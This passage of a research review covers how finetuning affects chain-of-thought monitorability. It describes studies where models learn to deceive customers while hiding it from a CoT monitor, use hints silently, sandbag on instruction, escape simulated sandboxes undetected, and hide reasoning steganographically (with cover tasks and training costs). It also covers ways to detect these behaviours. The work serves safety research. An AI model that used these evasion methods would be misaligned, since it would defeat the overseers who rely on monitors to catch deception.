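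They measured how much the trace influenced the answer by cutting it off after every token, a finer version of the test that Lobo and colleagues had used. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its final answer after seeing only the first $k$ of the trace's $T$ tokens. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model assigns 95% probability to its answer before the first token of reasoning and that probability never changes, CIR is 0. If the probability jumps from 5% to 95% halfway through the trace, CIR is about 0.36 bits.

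CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks. It ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, where the model's answer was almost fixed before it began to reason.

The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether the trace makes sense by itself. GPT-4o-mini reads the trace with the answer removed and guesses the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. If the guesses agree, the trace counts as sufficient. Sufficiency fell on 17 tasks. This measure is less relevant to oversight, because a monitor normally sees the question too, and a trace that doesn't restate the question might still contain a lot of useful information.

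Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks with smaller gains, they tended to fall substantially. In geometry problems, the trained model worked out slopes and line equations that led to its answer. In matrix problems, it often wrote a vague plan and still answered correctly.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could do many of these tasks without written reasoning, so they also trained it to answer directly. On the tasks whose traces scored low on both measures by the end of training, the model did about as well or better without written reasoning. RL for correct answers had improved the model's answers on those tasks, but the model didn't need the trace to produce them. Where the model needed the trace to learn the task, training seems to have strengthened the connection between the trace and the answer.

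This could happen without any mistake by the third party, since rewarding correct answers is the standard recipe. The models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, small enough to finetune on a small budget. Thinking Machines found that even rank-1 adapters can match full finetuning in RL on mathematics, which suggests that adapters could have the same effect. However, Yu and colleagues started from chat models that had never been trained to reason in this way. Traces that began with high scores tended to keep them (the correlation between initial and final values was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for sufficiency), so someone who adapts an existing reasoning model may see a smaller loss. In the same study, some supervised finetuning beforehand and extra rewards for the two measures each helped prevent the loss.

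### A model that uses hints silently

A trace can also present a detailed argument for an answer that the model got from somewhere else. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used RL to build a model organism of this problem from Gemma 3 1B. The model answers 98% of multiple-choice questions correctly when they come with a hint and 38% when they don't. Its reasoning never mentions the hint and instead offers a plausible argument for the chosen answer.

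The result shows that a very small model can learn this behaviour, but not how often it would arise by accident, because Singhal and Kumar set out to create it. Something similar might happen if a finetuner's prompts accidentally revealed the answers, for example through a leftover label. A reward for correct answers would then reinforce using the label, whether or not the model mentioned it in its trace. If the test questions had the same flaw, the finetuner would see excellent accuracy.

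They also looked for the change inside the model using transcoders, which reconstruct a model's internal activity from learned features. Transcoders trained on the original Gemma reconstructed the finetuned model's activity poorly in layers 20 to 23, which suggests that RL had added new computation there. Two features were active on every tested prompt in the finetuned model and on none in the original.

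These tools could not isolate the use of hints, though. The part of the change specific to hints was about a tenth of the total, and the transcoders could not distinguish it from harmless changes in format. Singhal and Kumar also found that the change was similar whether the hint was right or wrong (correlation 0.971), which they take as proof of a concealment mechanism that works regardless of content. The correlation doesn't prove this, because a change in format would affect both conditions and could produce the same result.

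### Documents about a monitor

A model can also learn about monitoring from text alone. Haskins and colleagues trained eight models on synthetic documents, which a language model writes to teach another model something about the world. The documents contained no example traces, and this part of the study used no rewards.

In the main task, the model plays a customer-support agent with internal information about a fictional company's products, and a customer asks about a defect. The first set of documents taught the model to hide known defects. Haskins and colleagues then made two copies of this model. They trained one, the control, on more documents of the same kind. They trained the other, the monitor-aware model, on an equal number of documents about a CoT monitor that looks for signs of this deception and whose alarms lead to the model's shutdown.

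The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120b as percentages of all responses. The last row follows from the other two.

| Outcome | Control | Monitor-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive and caught by the monitor | 44.7 | 12.0 |
| Deceptive and not caught | 1.7 | 25.7 |
| Share of deceptive responses caught | 96 | 32 |

The monitor-aware model deceived customers somewhat less often (37.7% of responses, compared with 46.4%), but the monitor missed about two thirds of those cases. In conversations where the product had a defect, undetected deception rose from 3.1% to 50.9%, and it rose in all eight models.

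The monitor-aware model deceived customers undetected in 25.7% of responses with reasoning turned on, but deceived them in only 16.6% with reasoning turned off. Haskins and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the model deceive, even though the monitor didn't detect how from the trace.

The main change was that fewer of the monitor-aware model's traces mentioned the defect. A grading model judged whether each trace could have come from a conversation about a product with no defect. It ruled this out for 93.8% of the control's traces but only 38.4% of the monitor-aware model's. Instead of discussing the defect, the monitor-aware model often deliberated in general terms about what to tell the customer. Similar deliberation would also appear in an innocent conversation.

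The effect was much smaller on a task that depended more on reasoning, in which the model had to construct a complete command to steal login credentials. Detection fell by 7.4% on turns when gpt-oss-120b carried out the theft and by 22.5% on its other turns, because the model stopped mentioning the side task when it didn't need to. As in the persona experiment, training removed unnecessary disclosure more easily than it removed reasoning the model needed.

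Training an adapter is enough to produce this effect. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reproduces it by training gpt-oss-120b on Haskins and colleagues' documents, using LoRA on Tinker. The monitor then caught 39.5% of deceptive responses, close to the 32% in the original experiment. Its overall accuracy was 75.4%, so an operator who looked only at accuracy might not notice that it missed most deceptive responses. The reproduction was the starting point for an attempt to repair the model.

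### The part that controllability plays

Across the eight models, Haskins and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between controllability and the fall in the monitor's detection rate. It rose to 0.90 when they counted only instructions that require restructuring the reasoning, and excluded those about individual characters, such as changing letter case. With only eight models, one or two unusual ones could change these figures considerably. The correlations are still much stronger than those Van Deventer and colleagues found across twelve models, perhaps because the models Haskins and colleagues studied had learned a reason to leave something out of their reasoning.

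OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also finds that RL and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. A third party might therefore unintentionally give a model more control over its traces with one dataset and information about monitoring with another.

Models that know about a monitor can also learn to evade it faster when it penalizes them. In Haskins and colleagues' experiment with the programming loophole, monitor-aware models and controls started with similar rates of undetected hacking, but the monitor-aware models learned to hack undetected about 40% faster. The documents in this experiment described the monitor that supplied the penalty, so the monitor-aware models had less to discover by trial and error.

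### Concealment or confidentiality

A commenter on Haskins and colleagues' summary of the work suggests that the monitor-aware model may be following a confidentiality rule, not trying to escape detection. The fictional company forbids confirming internal information to outsiders, and the documents teach the model that something outside the conversation reads its trace. The model may therefore extend the rule to its trace. It may even have stopped using the information about the defect, in which case the trace would omit nothing that influenced the answer.

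The result with reasoning turned off is some evidence against that last possibility, because the model deceived customers more than twice as often when it could reason. But thinking in general terms about what to share could have raised the rate by reminding the model of the rule, even if the model never used the details of the defect. The commenter suggests testing whether the model has become worse at other tasks that require those details, or looking for the details in its internal activations. Neither result is available, so the question remains open.

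Under both readings, a customer gets a false answer and the monitor in this experiment does not flag it. In other settings, a confidentiality rule should affect only information that the model treats as internal, while a learned aim of avoiding detection could affect any behaviour the model expects a monitor to flag.

Haskins and colleagues similarly can't tell how much of the effect comes from the model reasoning about its situation and how much from a simple habit, learned from the documents, of avoiding certain concepts. They also note that their monitor was probably simpler than the best ones in use, and that their documents gave the model far more concentrated information about monitoring than ordinary pretraining would. They present the work as a demonstration that such concealment can emerge, and don't claim that it is likely in today's models.

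A company that finetunes a support model on its handbook might well include a rule about confidential information and a page on how it monitors its AI systems. If the confidentiality interpretation is right, those are the two main causes of the effect, and neither would look suspicious to someone reviewing the data. But one page is much weaker than a whole training set about a monitor, and Haskins and colleagues' models had also learned to deceive customers beforehand. Nobody has yet measured how few such documents are enough to produce the effect.

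## Encoded and hidden reasoning: how hard it is to learn and how it is detected

The models that Haskins and colleagues trained evaded the monitor by leaving incriminating facts out of their traces. Omission works less well when the task requires written reasoning, but a model could still write that reasoning in a form that the monitor can't read or can't recognise as reasoning.

Disguised reasoning would undermine the best argument for CoT monitoring. If a task requires long written reasoning and the trace contains none, an overseer can normally infer that the model isn't doing the task. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) argues that this inference holds unless the model can disguise its reasoning as something else, and measures how easily models learn to do so.

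### Three abilities

Research on this subject often runs together three abilities that Schulz and colleagues keep apart.

In steganographic messaging, a model hides information it already has inside ordinary-looking text, so it doesn't have to work that information out. For example, it might be given a password in its prompt and hide it in a product description.

In encoded reasoning, a model works through a problem in a form that readers can't follow, such as a private shorthand, and doesn't disguise the reasoning as harmless text. A monitor can't tell what the model is reasoning about but can easily see that the text is strange.

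In steganographic reasoning, a model works through one problem inside text that appears to be about another. For example, a trace might seem to explain train speeds while the model uses it to track a different calculation.

Steganographic reasoning combines messaging, which involves no computation, with encoded reasoning, which involves no visible question. At each step, the model has to recover its last hidden result from the text, compute the next one and hide it in the following words, which must also make sense as an answer to the visible question. Schulz and colleagues suspect that the combination is hard because the model must do all this in a single pass through its layers, but they did not test this explanation.

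Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025) showed in toy tasks that a model penalised for using certain words can learn to reason with substitutes (*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*). They call this steganographic, but terminology varies between papers, and it counts as encoded reasoning under the definitions above.

### How much training each ability takes

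Schulz and colleagues turned off the models' normal reasoning and tested all three abilities in the answer. Models control their answers much better than their reasoning traces, so this setup separates the difficulty of hiding reasoning from the difficulty of controlling a trace.

In the steganographic reasoning task, each model had to answer an ordinary question while carrying out a hidden calculation, either a running sum or a shell game in which it tracked a ball under five moving cups. It had to record each intermediate result in surface features of its answer, following a rule that the researchers usually supplied. In the messaging task, the prompt gave the results and the model only had to record them. The encoded reasoning task had no ordinary question.

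With prompting alone, several of eight frontier models hid messages accurately without looking suspicious to a monitor, but almost none could hide reasoning this way. They typically recorded the first few results correctly and then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models computed those first results internally and then hid them in the text as messages, rather than using the text to reason.

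RL produced the same pattern in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging in about 100 steps. After 760 steps of training in steganographic reasoning, it recorded 69% of the results correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The penalty for looking suspicious doesn't explain the difference, because messaging carried the same penalty. Letting the model devise its own rule didn't help.

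With SFT, the models no longer had to discover the behaviour by trial and error. The table shows how many steps each model took to record 95% of the results correctly. For models that never reached 95%, it shows the length of the run and the final accuracy. Guessing would give 33% accuracy on the sum and 20% on the shell game.

| Model | Sum: messaging | Sum: steganographic reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: steganographic reasoning |
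|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not in 1,400 (40%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,000 | not in 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not in 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | not in 19,000 (50%) |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not in 2,000 (36%) | not tested | not tested |

Encoded reasoning took at most 200 steps in each of these cases. Steganographic reasoning succeeded in 6 of 11 and took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging.

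Two of the five failures are weak evidence because training may have ended too early. Inkling, the largest model at 975 billion parameters, and Qwen on the shell game trained for only about twice as long as they had needed for messaging, and all six successes took longer than that. The Inkling run is therefore little evidence about whether steganographic reasoning stays hard for larger models.

A model may record the right results without using them. To test for this, Schulz and colleagues changed one hidden result partway through and let the model continue. If the model was using its hidden results, the error should have carried forward. After the first three or four results, no model recovered the correct sequence, and most carried the error forward. But Nemotron-3-Super, which counts as a success on the sum, returned to the correct values in 43% of later results and followed the error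 in 28%. Schulz and colleagues call this good but not conclusive evidence that the successful models were reasoning through the text.

### A convenient cover

Steganographic reasoning was much easier when the visible task was to choose items to pack under a weight limit by trying many arbitrary combinations and keeping the best. The task doesn't determine which combinations to try, so the model can use these choices to encode its hidden calculation without conflicting with what the visible text requires or making the answer worse.

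With this cover and a few examples in the prompt, GPT-5.5 got the hidden calculation right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it wrote nothing down. The other eight models failed. With RL training, the Qwen model that had stalled at 69% reached 100% within about 20 steps.

A more realistic version dropped the reward for intermediate results and rewarded the model for getting the final hidden answer right and not looking suspicious. The 35-billion-parameter model stayed at chance for all 40 steps, but a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 100% by step 30. It started recording its intermediate results because doing so helped it get the answer right. The prompt still supplied the rule for recording them, so the model didn't have to invent one.

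Schulz and colleagues point out that the transcripts of AI agents are full of arbitrary choices, such as the names of variables in a program. It is unknown whether an agent could use these choices as easily as it used the packing problem.

The experiments mostly made learning easier than it would be in practice by using simple calculations, explicit instructions and frequent feedback. However, they trained mainly small and medium-sized models and tested frontier models only by prompting. A different rule might have been easier to learn.

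### Frontier models and rows of dots

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) also tested frontier models by prompting. A model that solves a problem while writing hidden notes might be benefiting only from the extra computation involved in writing more text, so for comparison Karpov also had each model write 400 full stops before answering. The full stops give the model time to compute, but they can't store an intermediate result.

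The experiment used arithmetic, equations and mazes at a difficulty where each model usually succeeded with ordinary written reasoning and failed without it. Karpov counted a success only if the model got the hidden answer right, the monitor noticed nothing, and the model failed the same problem both with dots in place of reasoning and with no reasoning at all. The success rate was zero in most of the 18 combinations of model and task and never exceeded 11%.

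Karpov then counted the problems each model solved with only one of the two methods. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems only with dots and none only with hidden reasoning. The corresponding counts were 35 and 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 18 and 9 for GPT-5.4, and 14 and 11 for GPT-5.4-mini. The GPT results are too close to show that hidden reasoning was worse than dots, but no model did better with it.

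Hiding a given sequence of numbers was much easier. Claude Opus 4.5 hid 92% of the numbers correctly in sequences with four digits in total, and hid every sequence of eight single-digit numbers without error. Its accuracy fell to 29% at 16 digits. The monitor caught about 1% of the responses in which the model hid single-digit numbers. Average accuracy rose from 43% to 55% over three versions of Claude Opus. Newer GPT models did worse than GPT-4.1, partly because they refused more often. Refusals are weak evidence of what a model could do after finetuning.

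### Testing what a trace contributes

A monitor that only reads a trace may miss disguised reasoning. Someone who can run the model can also measure how altering the trace affects the answer, as Lobo and colleagues did by cutting the trace short. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) proposes three such measures. Each compares $p$, the probability that the model gives its answer after its own trace, with $p'$, the probability that it gives that answer after an altered trace.

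Necessity removes the trace. Substantivity replaces it with a trace of the same length about an unrelated problem. Both use the formula

$$\frac{\log p - \log p'}{-(\log p + \log p')}$$

which is near 0 if the change makes no difference and approaches 1 if the answer becomes very improbable. Paraphrasability has another model reword the trace without changing its meaning. Its formula has the opposite sign, so it is near 0 if the rewording does no harm and approaches −1 if it makes the answer very improbable.

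Together, the measures should distinguish healthy reasoning from three problems:

| Kind of trace | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | positive | near 0 | positive |
| Encoded: the reasoning is in a code | positive | negative | positive |
| Internalised: the model computes while writing irrelevant text | positive | near 0 | near 0 |
| Post-hoc: the model already had its answer | near 0 | unpredictable | unpredictable |

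The scores are easy to misread. If removing the trace lowers the answer's probability from 90% to 10%, necessity is 0.91. If the probability only drops from 99% to 90%, necessity is still 0.83, even though the model would nearly always give the same answer without the trace. Liu and colleagues therefore compare a model's scores before and after finetuning.

They trained rank-8 adapters for Olmo-3-7B-Think on three kinds of puzzle that a similar model rarely solved without written reasoning. One set of adapters learned from correct traces and served as the healthy comparison. The others each learned to show post-hoc, encoded or internalised reasoning. Necessity distinguished the post-hoc models from the healthy ones, paraphrasability distinguished the encoded models, and substantivity distinguished the internalised models.

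The signals developed at different speeds. The warning from paraphrasability was clearest early in training and tended to fade later, most visibly on one of the puzzles, so a deployer who receives only the finished adapter could miss it. The encoded and internalised models were hard to train without losing accuracy, which may have distorted some of the scores.

The test was easier than a real inspection would be. Even during evaluation, the prompt gave the post-hoc models the correct answer and gave the encoded models their code. An adapter that had learned a private code would presumably use it unprompted, and the deployer wouldn't know what to look for. The measures also need the model's token probabilities, which a deployer has when running open weights but may not get from a developer's service.

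### Two readers and a gap

Paraphrasing is a doubtful test for steganography in particular. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, note that some hidden messages survive it. A paraphraser can also drop a legitimate step, which makes a trace with no hidden content look encoded. Comparing a trace with normal text doesn't solve the problem, because nobody has a collection of traces known to be free of hidden content.

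They propose measuring how much a trace helps two different readers. One is the model that wrote it. The other is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know any code. Both attempt the same task with and without the trace. If the trace improves the writer's accuracy by $I_w$ and the outsider's by $I_o$, the steganographic gap is $I_w - I_o$. Dividing by $I_w$ gives a normalised gap:

$$1 - \frac{I_o}{I_w}$$

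This is 0 if the trace helps both readers equally and 1 if it helps only the writer.

Anwar and colleagues trained a model to track coin flips using code words. Its traces raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points and that of a model that knew half the code words by 37, a gap of 15 points, or 0.29 when normalised (1 − 37/52). For a model that knew none of the code words, the normalised gap was 0.92, so the traces raised its accuracy by about 4 points.

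The result depends on the outside reader. In another coin-flip test, the gap shrank when the outside reader had more time to think, because that reader began to work out the code. A weak outside reader can produce a gap even when the trace hides nothing, so Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several outside readers. The writer could also shrink the gap by deliberately doing badly on the test.

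The gap also depends on the task. In one experiment, researchers disguised the words in traces but left the numbers alone. An outsider could still use the traces to answer the original questions, so the gap was close to zero. But when the task was to detect whether a trace mentioned being evaluated, the gap grew sharply as more of the words were disguised. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance what a model might be hiding, and needs test cases with known answers.

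Even a gap of zero on the right question can be misleading. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write more negative summaries of loan applications from English people than from Welsh people, without mentioning nationality. When they later asked the trained model and its base model for the applicant's nationality, the summaries helped neither, so the gap was zero even though nationality had shaped the summaries.

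This method looks well suited to third-party adapters. The deployer usually has the base model, which could serve as the outsider because it has similar abilities and was not trained on the adapter's data. The base model may also be relatively good at decoding the adapter's reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher, the gap was smaller with GPT-4.1 models as outsiders than with GPT-5 models. They suggest that models from the same family can partly decode each other's text, or that the newer models have stricter guardrails.

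### Reading encoded reasoning from the inside

With open weights, a deployer may be able to recover encoded reasoning without breaking the code. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a rank-8 adapter that made a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model write its traces in a simple cipher and its answers in plain English. They then tried to reconstruct the reasoning from the model's internal activations.

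The main tool was the logit lens. A language model turns the activations of its last layer into a choice of next token, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer. In the middle-to-late layers, it often revealed the English word that the model was about to write in cipher. It worked best around layer 58 and much less well at layer 40.

Without using the cipher, Fang and Marks collected these words over the whole trace, dropped repetitions and had a small language model turn them into readable English. A larger model compared the result with the true reasoning. Reconstructions from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40, and scores improved further when Fang and Marks kept only the words that the logit lens gave with high confidence.

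The training may have made this unusually easy. The adapter learned from the model's own English reasoning converted into cipher, so the simplest solution was probably to keep reasoning in English and convert each word at the end. A code that developed during RL might not map onto English word by word. Fang and Marks also tested only an obvious cipher, not reasoning disguised as ordinary text.

Internal activations may also help detect hidden messages. *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) reports that adapters can pass hidden messages with a small loss of general ability. Probes on a model's activations can often detect this, although output statistics don't distinguish it from ordinary finetuning.

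### What is within reach of a small adapter

Adapters of rank 8 to 32 were enough to teach all three abilities in at least some settings, but the abilities differ greatly in how hard they are to teach and how likely they are to be detected.

Models quickly learn encoded reasoning for simple calculations, but Liu and colleagues found that it can reduce accuracy on harder material. It is also the easiest kind to notice. When Schulz and colleagues put meaningless code words at the start of ordinary answers, their monitor gave an average suspicion score of 9.9 out of 10, compared with 1.5 or less for unaltered answers. A deployer who reads a few traces would probably notice too, even if they couldn't decode them.

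Models can easily learn to hide messages in their text, and the messages are hard to detect. After RL, the Qwen model's messages had an average suspicion score of 1.1. A monitor that knew the encoding rule could have read them directly, but a deployer wouldn't normally know it. Such messages could leak private data, but they don't let a model do a long hidden calculation.

Steganographic reasoning is harder to learn, though training for it is not very expensive. The Qwen model was trained on about 8,000 examples before it could hide messages reliably in the running-sum experiment, and about 163,000 before it could reason steganographically. At 1,000 tokens per example and Tinker's July 2026 rate for Qwen3-8B, that training would cost about $3.50 and $72, respectively, though a larger model would cost more. An ordinary finetuner lacks a dataset of correctly disguised reasoning, which somebody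 would have to build on purpose.

RL is the more plausible way for steganographic reasoning to arise by accident. In these experiments, RL worked only with the convenient cover task, and in those runs the model already had a rule for hiding its results. An adapter trained by RL for ordinary purposes has neither the cover task nor the rule, and a model can leave something out of the trace without encoding it. Accidental steganographic reasoning therefore seems unlikely in small models for now, but the success of the 397-billion-parameter model makes this less certain for large ones.

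Early tests may also give little warning. On the running sum, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B got no complete hidden sequence right in the first 4,300 steps of SFT. Its accuracy was still below 10% at about step 9,500, then rose above 90% within another 900 steps.

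## Observations of released models and of adapters in use

How much a finetuned model's reasoning trace reveals depends partly on how much the original model's trace revealed. The traces of OpenAI's recent models have been getting less revealing.

### Controllability in successive OpenAI models

On CoT-Control, a benchmark that tests whether models follow instructions about their reasoning traces, GPT-5 complied with 2.6% of instructions, GPT-5.1 with 6.0% and GPT-5.2 with 15.4%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a narrower measure for later models, counting only traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of those traces, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%.

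The two series aren't directly comparable, and joining them would make controllability appear to collapse after GPT-5.2 and then recover. The first series covers traces of every length, and short traces are much easier to control, so each score depends on how long the model's traces tend to be. Suppose 35% of a model's traces are short and the rest are around 1,000 tokens, and it complies in 40% of the short ones and 2% of the others. It would score about 15% in the first series and 2% in the second. The second series also leaves out software and tool-use tasks, though OpenAI found that this made little difference.

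Fixing the length makes the models easier to compare but hides part of the change. Astra tends to write shorter traces than Sol, so its lead is probably larger across all traces than within the length band.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested Astra using its own measure. Astra complied in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%, a ratio of about two instead of nearly four, so the size of the change depends on the test, though its direction is clear. As with earlier models, Astra's control weakened over longer stretches of reasoning.

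Some of this control looks harmless. Astra followed an instruction to solve a physics problem in alternating upper- and lower-case letters, and a monitor could still understand the solution. On the same problem, GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace discussing whether to obey the instruction, then broke it. In another example, Astra was told to think about anything except a trivia question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. It presumably recalled the answer without needing written reasoning, so the trace contained none for a monitor to read.

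### What Astra's traces leave out

OpenAI also ran its monitorability tests on Astra before any third party had trained it, and without asking it to hide anything. Monitors that read only the traces did worse with Astra than with Sol at most trace lengths. Most of the gap came from Astra's shorter traces, which were more often empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long traces of similar length. OpenAI had found in 2025 that longer traces are easier to monitor, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues' most heavily compressed models also lost monitorability.

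In two tests, one on health questions that came with a patient's opinion and one on destructive actions, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its traces were long. Astra's answers shifted when the experimenters changed the prompt, but the reasons in its traces seemed unrelated to the change. In the impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly described it as getting around a restriction. OpenAI does not regard this wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

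Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of this improvement is real, because Astra's answers acknowledged a hint more often. But in a test where both models leaked confidential figures, Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully, which is less reassuring. Monitors that saw both traces and actions generally did worse with Astra.

These results make the evidence about Astra's conduct harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. As in Baker and colleagues' training runs, fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or less disclosure of it. Astra also respected security boundaries better in separate tests of its behaviour, so at least part of the drop in flags probably reflects less misbehaviour.

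OpenAI then tested what Astra could hide when told to. It instructed Astra and Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading the traces caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes and nearly all of Sol's. Just mentioning the monitor made no clear difference. In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. The trace monitor caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention monitoring, and far fewer when it did. Astra wrote no reasoning for some of those attacks, but a monitor that also saw its actions caught every one.

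Astra could not hide reasoning that it needed to write out. OpenAI gave it maths problems that took between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve and told it to work on them secretly during a programming job. A monitor with full access always noticed. OpenAI concludes that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. This may be too optimistic, because a maths problem stands out in a programming job. Reasoning towards a harmful end might look much like the rest of the job, as Korbak and colleagues warned.

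Astra also responded differently from the persona-trained gpt-oss-20b to prompts about openness. Yong and colleagues restored much of gpt-oss-20b's monitorability by asking it to disclose its side task. On the impossible coding tasks, OpenAI could lower Astra's monitorability through prompting but could not raise it.

### Harder problems without written reasoning

Researchers measure no-CoT capability as a time horizon, the time a person typically needs for tasks the model gets right half the time without writing any reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

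In AISI's tests for the Astra system card, Sol's horizon on competition mathematics was 3.6 minutes and Astra's was 30.9 minutes. Astra's horizon was 8.6 times as long, which is slightly more than three doublings. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken about three years, but OpenAI released both models in 2026. AISI cautions that it had little time for testing and that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result.

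In December 2026, AISI published a fuller account, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, in which Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written reasoning. No model AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take more than about six minutes.

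A longer horizon leaves fewer tasks on which a model has to write out its reasoning, and it could also make ordinary finetuning riskier. When Twist and colleagues trained four models on chemistry answers without traces, three stopped writing out their reasoning and became more accurate. A more capable model could presumably skip its reasoning on harder tasks too without losing accuracy, so the finetuner might not notice. OpenAI says it has no current plans to let customers turn off Astra's reasoning, but someone finetuning an open-weight model of similar ability could turn off its reasoning by accident.

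AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their traces, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The models had explicit instructions to omit the content, and AISI gives no figures for how often models omit content in ordinary use.

If a trace reveals nothing, an operator has to rely on the model's actions, so AISI tested monitors that saw only actions. The models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unreleased model that AISI calls DERWENT. These figures exclude refusals. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version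 with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the rise in undetected escapes will reverse by itself.

In its September tests, AISI could generally understand Astra's raw traces, but they were more compressed than those of earlier models and contained more unclear phrases. Customers normally see only summaries, and in long simulated cyberattacks up to 80% of these were missing. If this also happens to customers who finetune through a developer's service, they will often have no reasoning to monitor, regardless of how the adapter has affected the trace.

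### Whether capability explains the decline

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), accepts that the company can rely less and less on CoT monitoring. OpenAI's researchers and outside observers disagree about why.

OpenAI is fairly confident that there was no significant grading of Astra's traces, and quite confident that architecture changes did not cause the rise in controllability. It found that controllability rose together with no-CoT capability. Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 position paper and a co-author of OpenAI's later study of the causes, attributes the loss of monitorability to a jump in intelligence. This is plausible, since a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning can use its trace to satisfy an instruction.

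The size of the jump is one reason for doubt. If horizons doubled every year, Astra's should have been between four and seven minutes. Contamination could explain some of the excess, but AISI doesn't know how much. Controllability also rose during reinforcement learning in Astra, whereas it fell in OpenAI's earlier work. An explanation based on capability would have to account for both results.

Architecture may also affect monitorability. Astra reportedly uses a small amount of recurrent depth, which means it passes activations through some layers more than once before writing a token. This allows longer chains of computation between tokens, which weakens the argument that long reasoning must pass through the text. OpenAI believes the effect on monitorability has been minimal.

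The training text has also changed, because the internet now contains many discussions of how AI companies read reasoning traces. Haskins and colleagues' models learned from documents about a monitor to leave things out, but nobody has shown that ordinary pretraining has the same effect.

In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how different stages of training affect no-CoT capability and controllability. It found that models with lower perplexity before reasoning training were better at reasoning without a trace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

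$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

Lower perplexity means better prediction, so this result supports the view that general capability makes models harder to monitor. But the study also found that some architecture changes improve how well models reason without writing out a chain of thought, and that RL and model-generated data can raise controllability. On OpenAI's own evidence, then, capability isn't the only cause, since monitorability also depends on the architecture and data that developers choose.

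The findings on architecture don't contradict the system card, which ruled out architecture only as a cause of greater controllability. Architecture could still have contributed to the loss of monitorability through no-CoT capability. OpenAI describes both measures as imperfect proxies for monitorability, yet concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they get more intelligent.

Rare effects would be hard to see in any of these averages. According to Redwood Research's review, the grader involved in OpenAI's earlier accident scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. Redwood gives the hypothetical example of a model that mentions a misaligned goal in 0.1% of its traces. The grader would score such a trace in about 15 of every million attempts, and the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while its monitorability score stayed the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer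 that they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons. OpenAI reports that the accident did not affect GPT-5.5, so it can't directly explain changes in every later model.

The cause matters to finetuners because it determines how easy the models they start from will be to monitor. If capability is responsible, open-weight models will become harder to monitor as they improve. If data and training methods matter more, developers of open-weight models may be able to avoid the problem, or may introduce it by training on traces from a more controllable model.

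### How open-weight developers train reasoning

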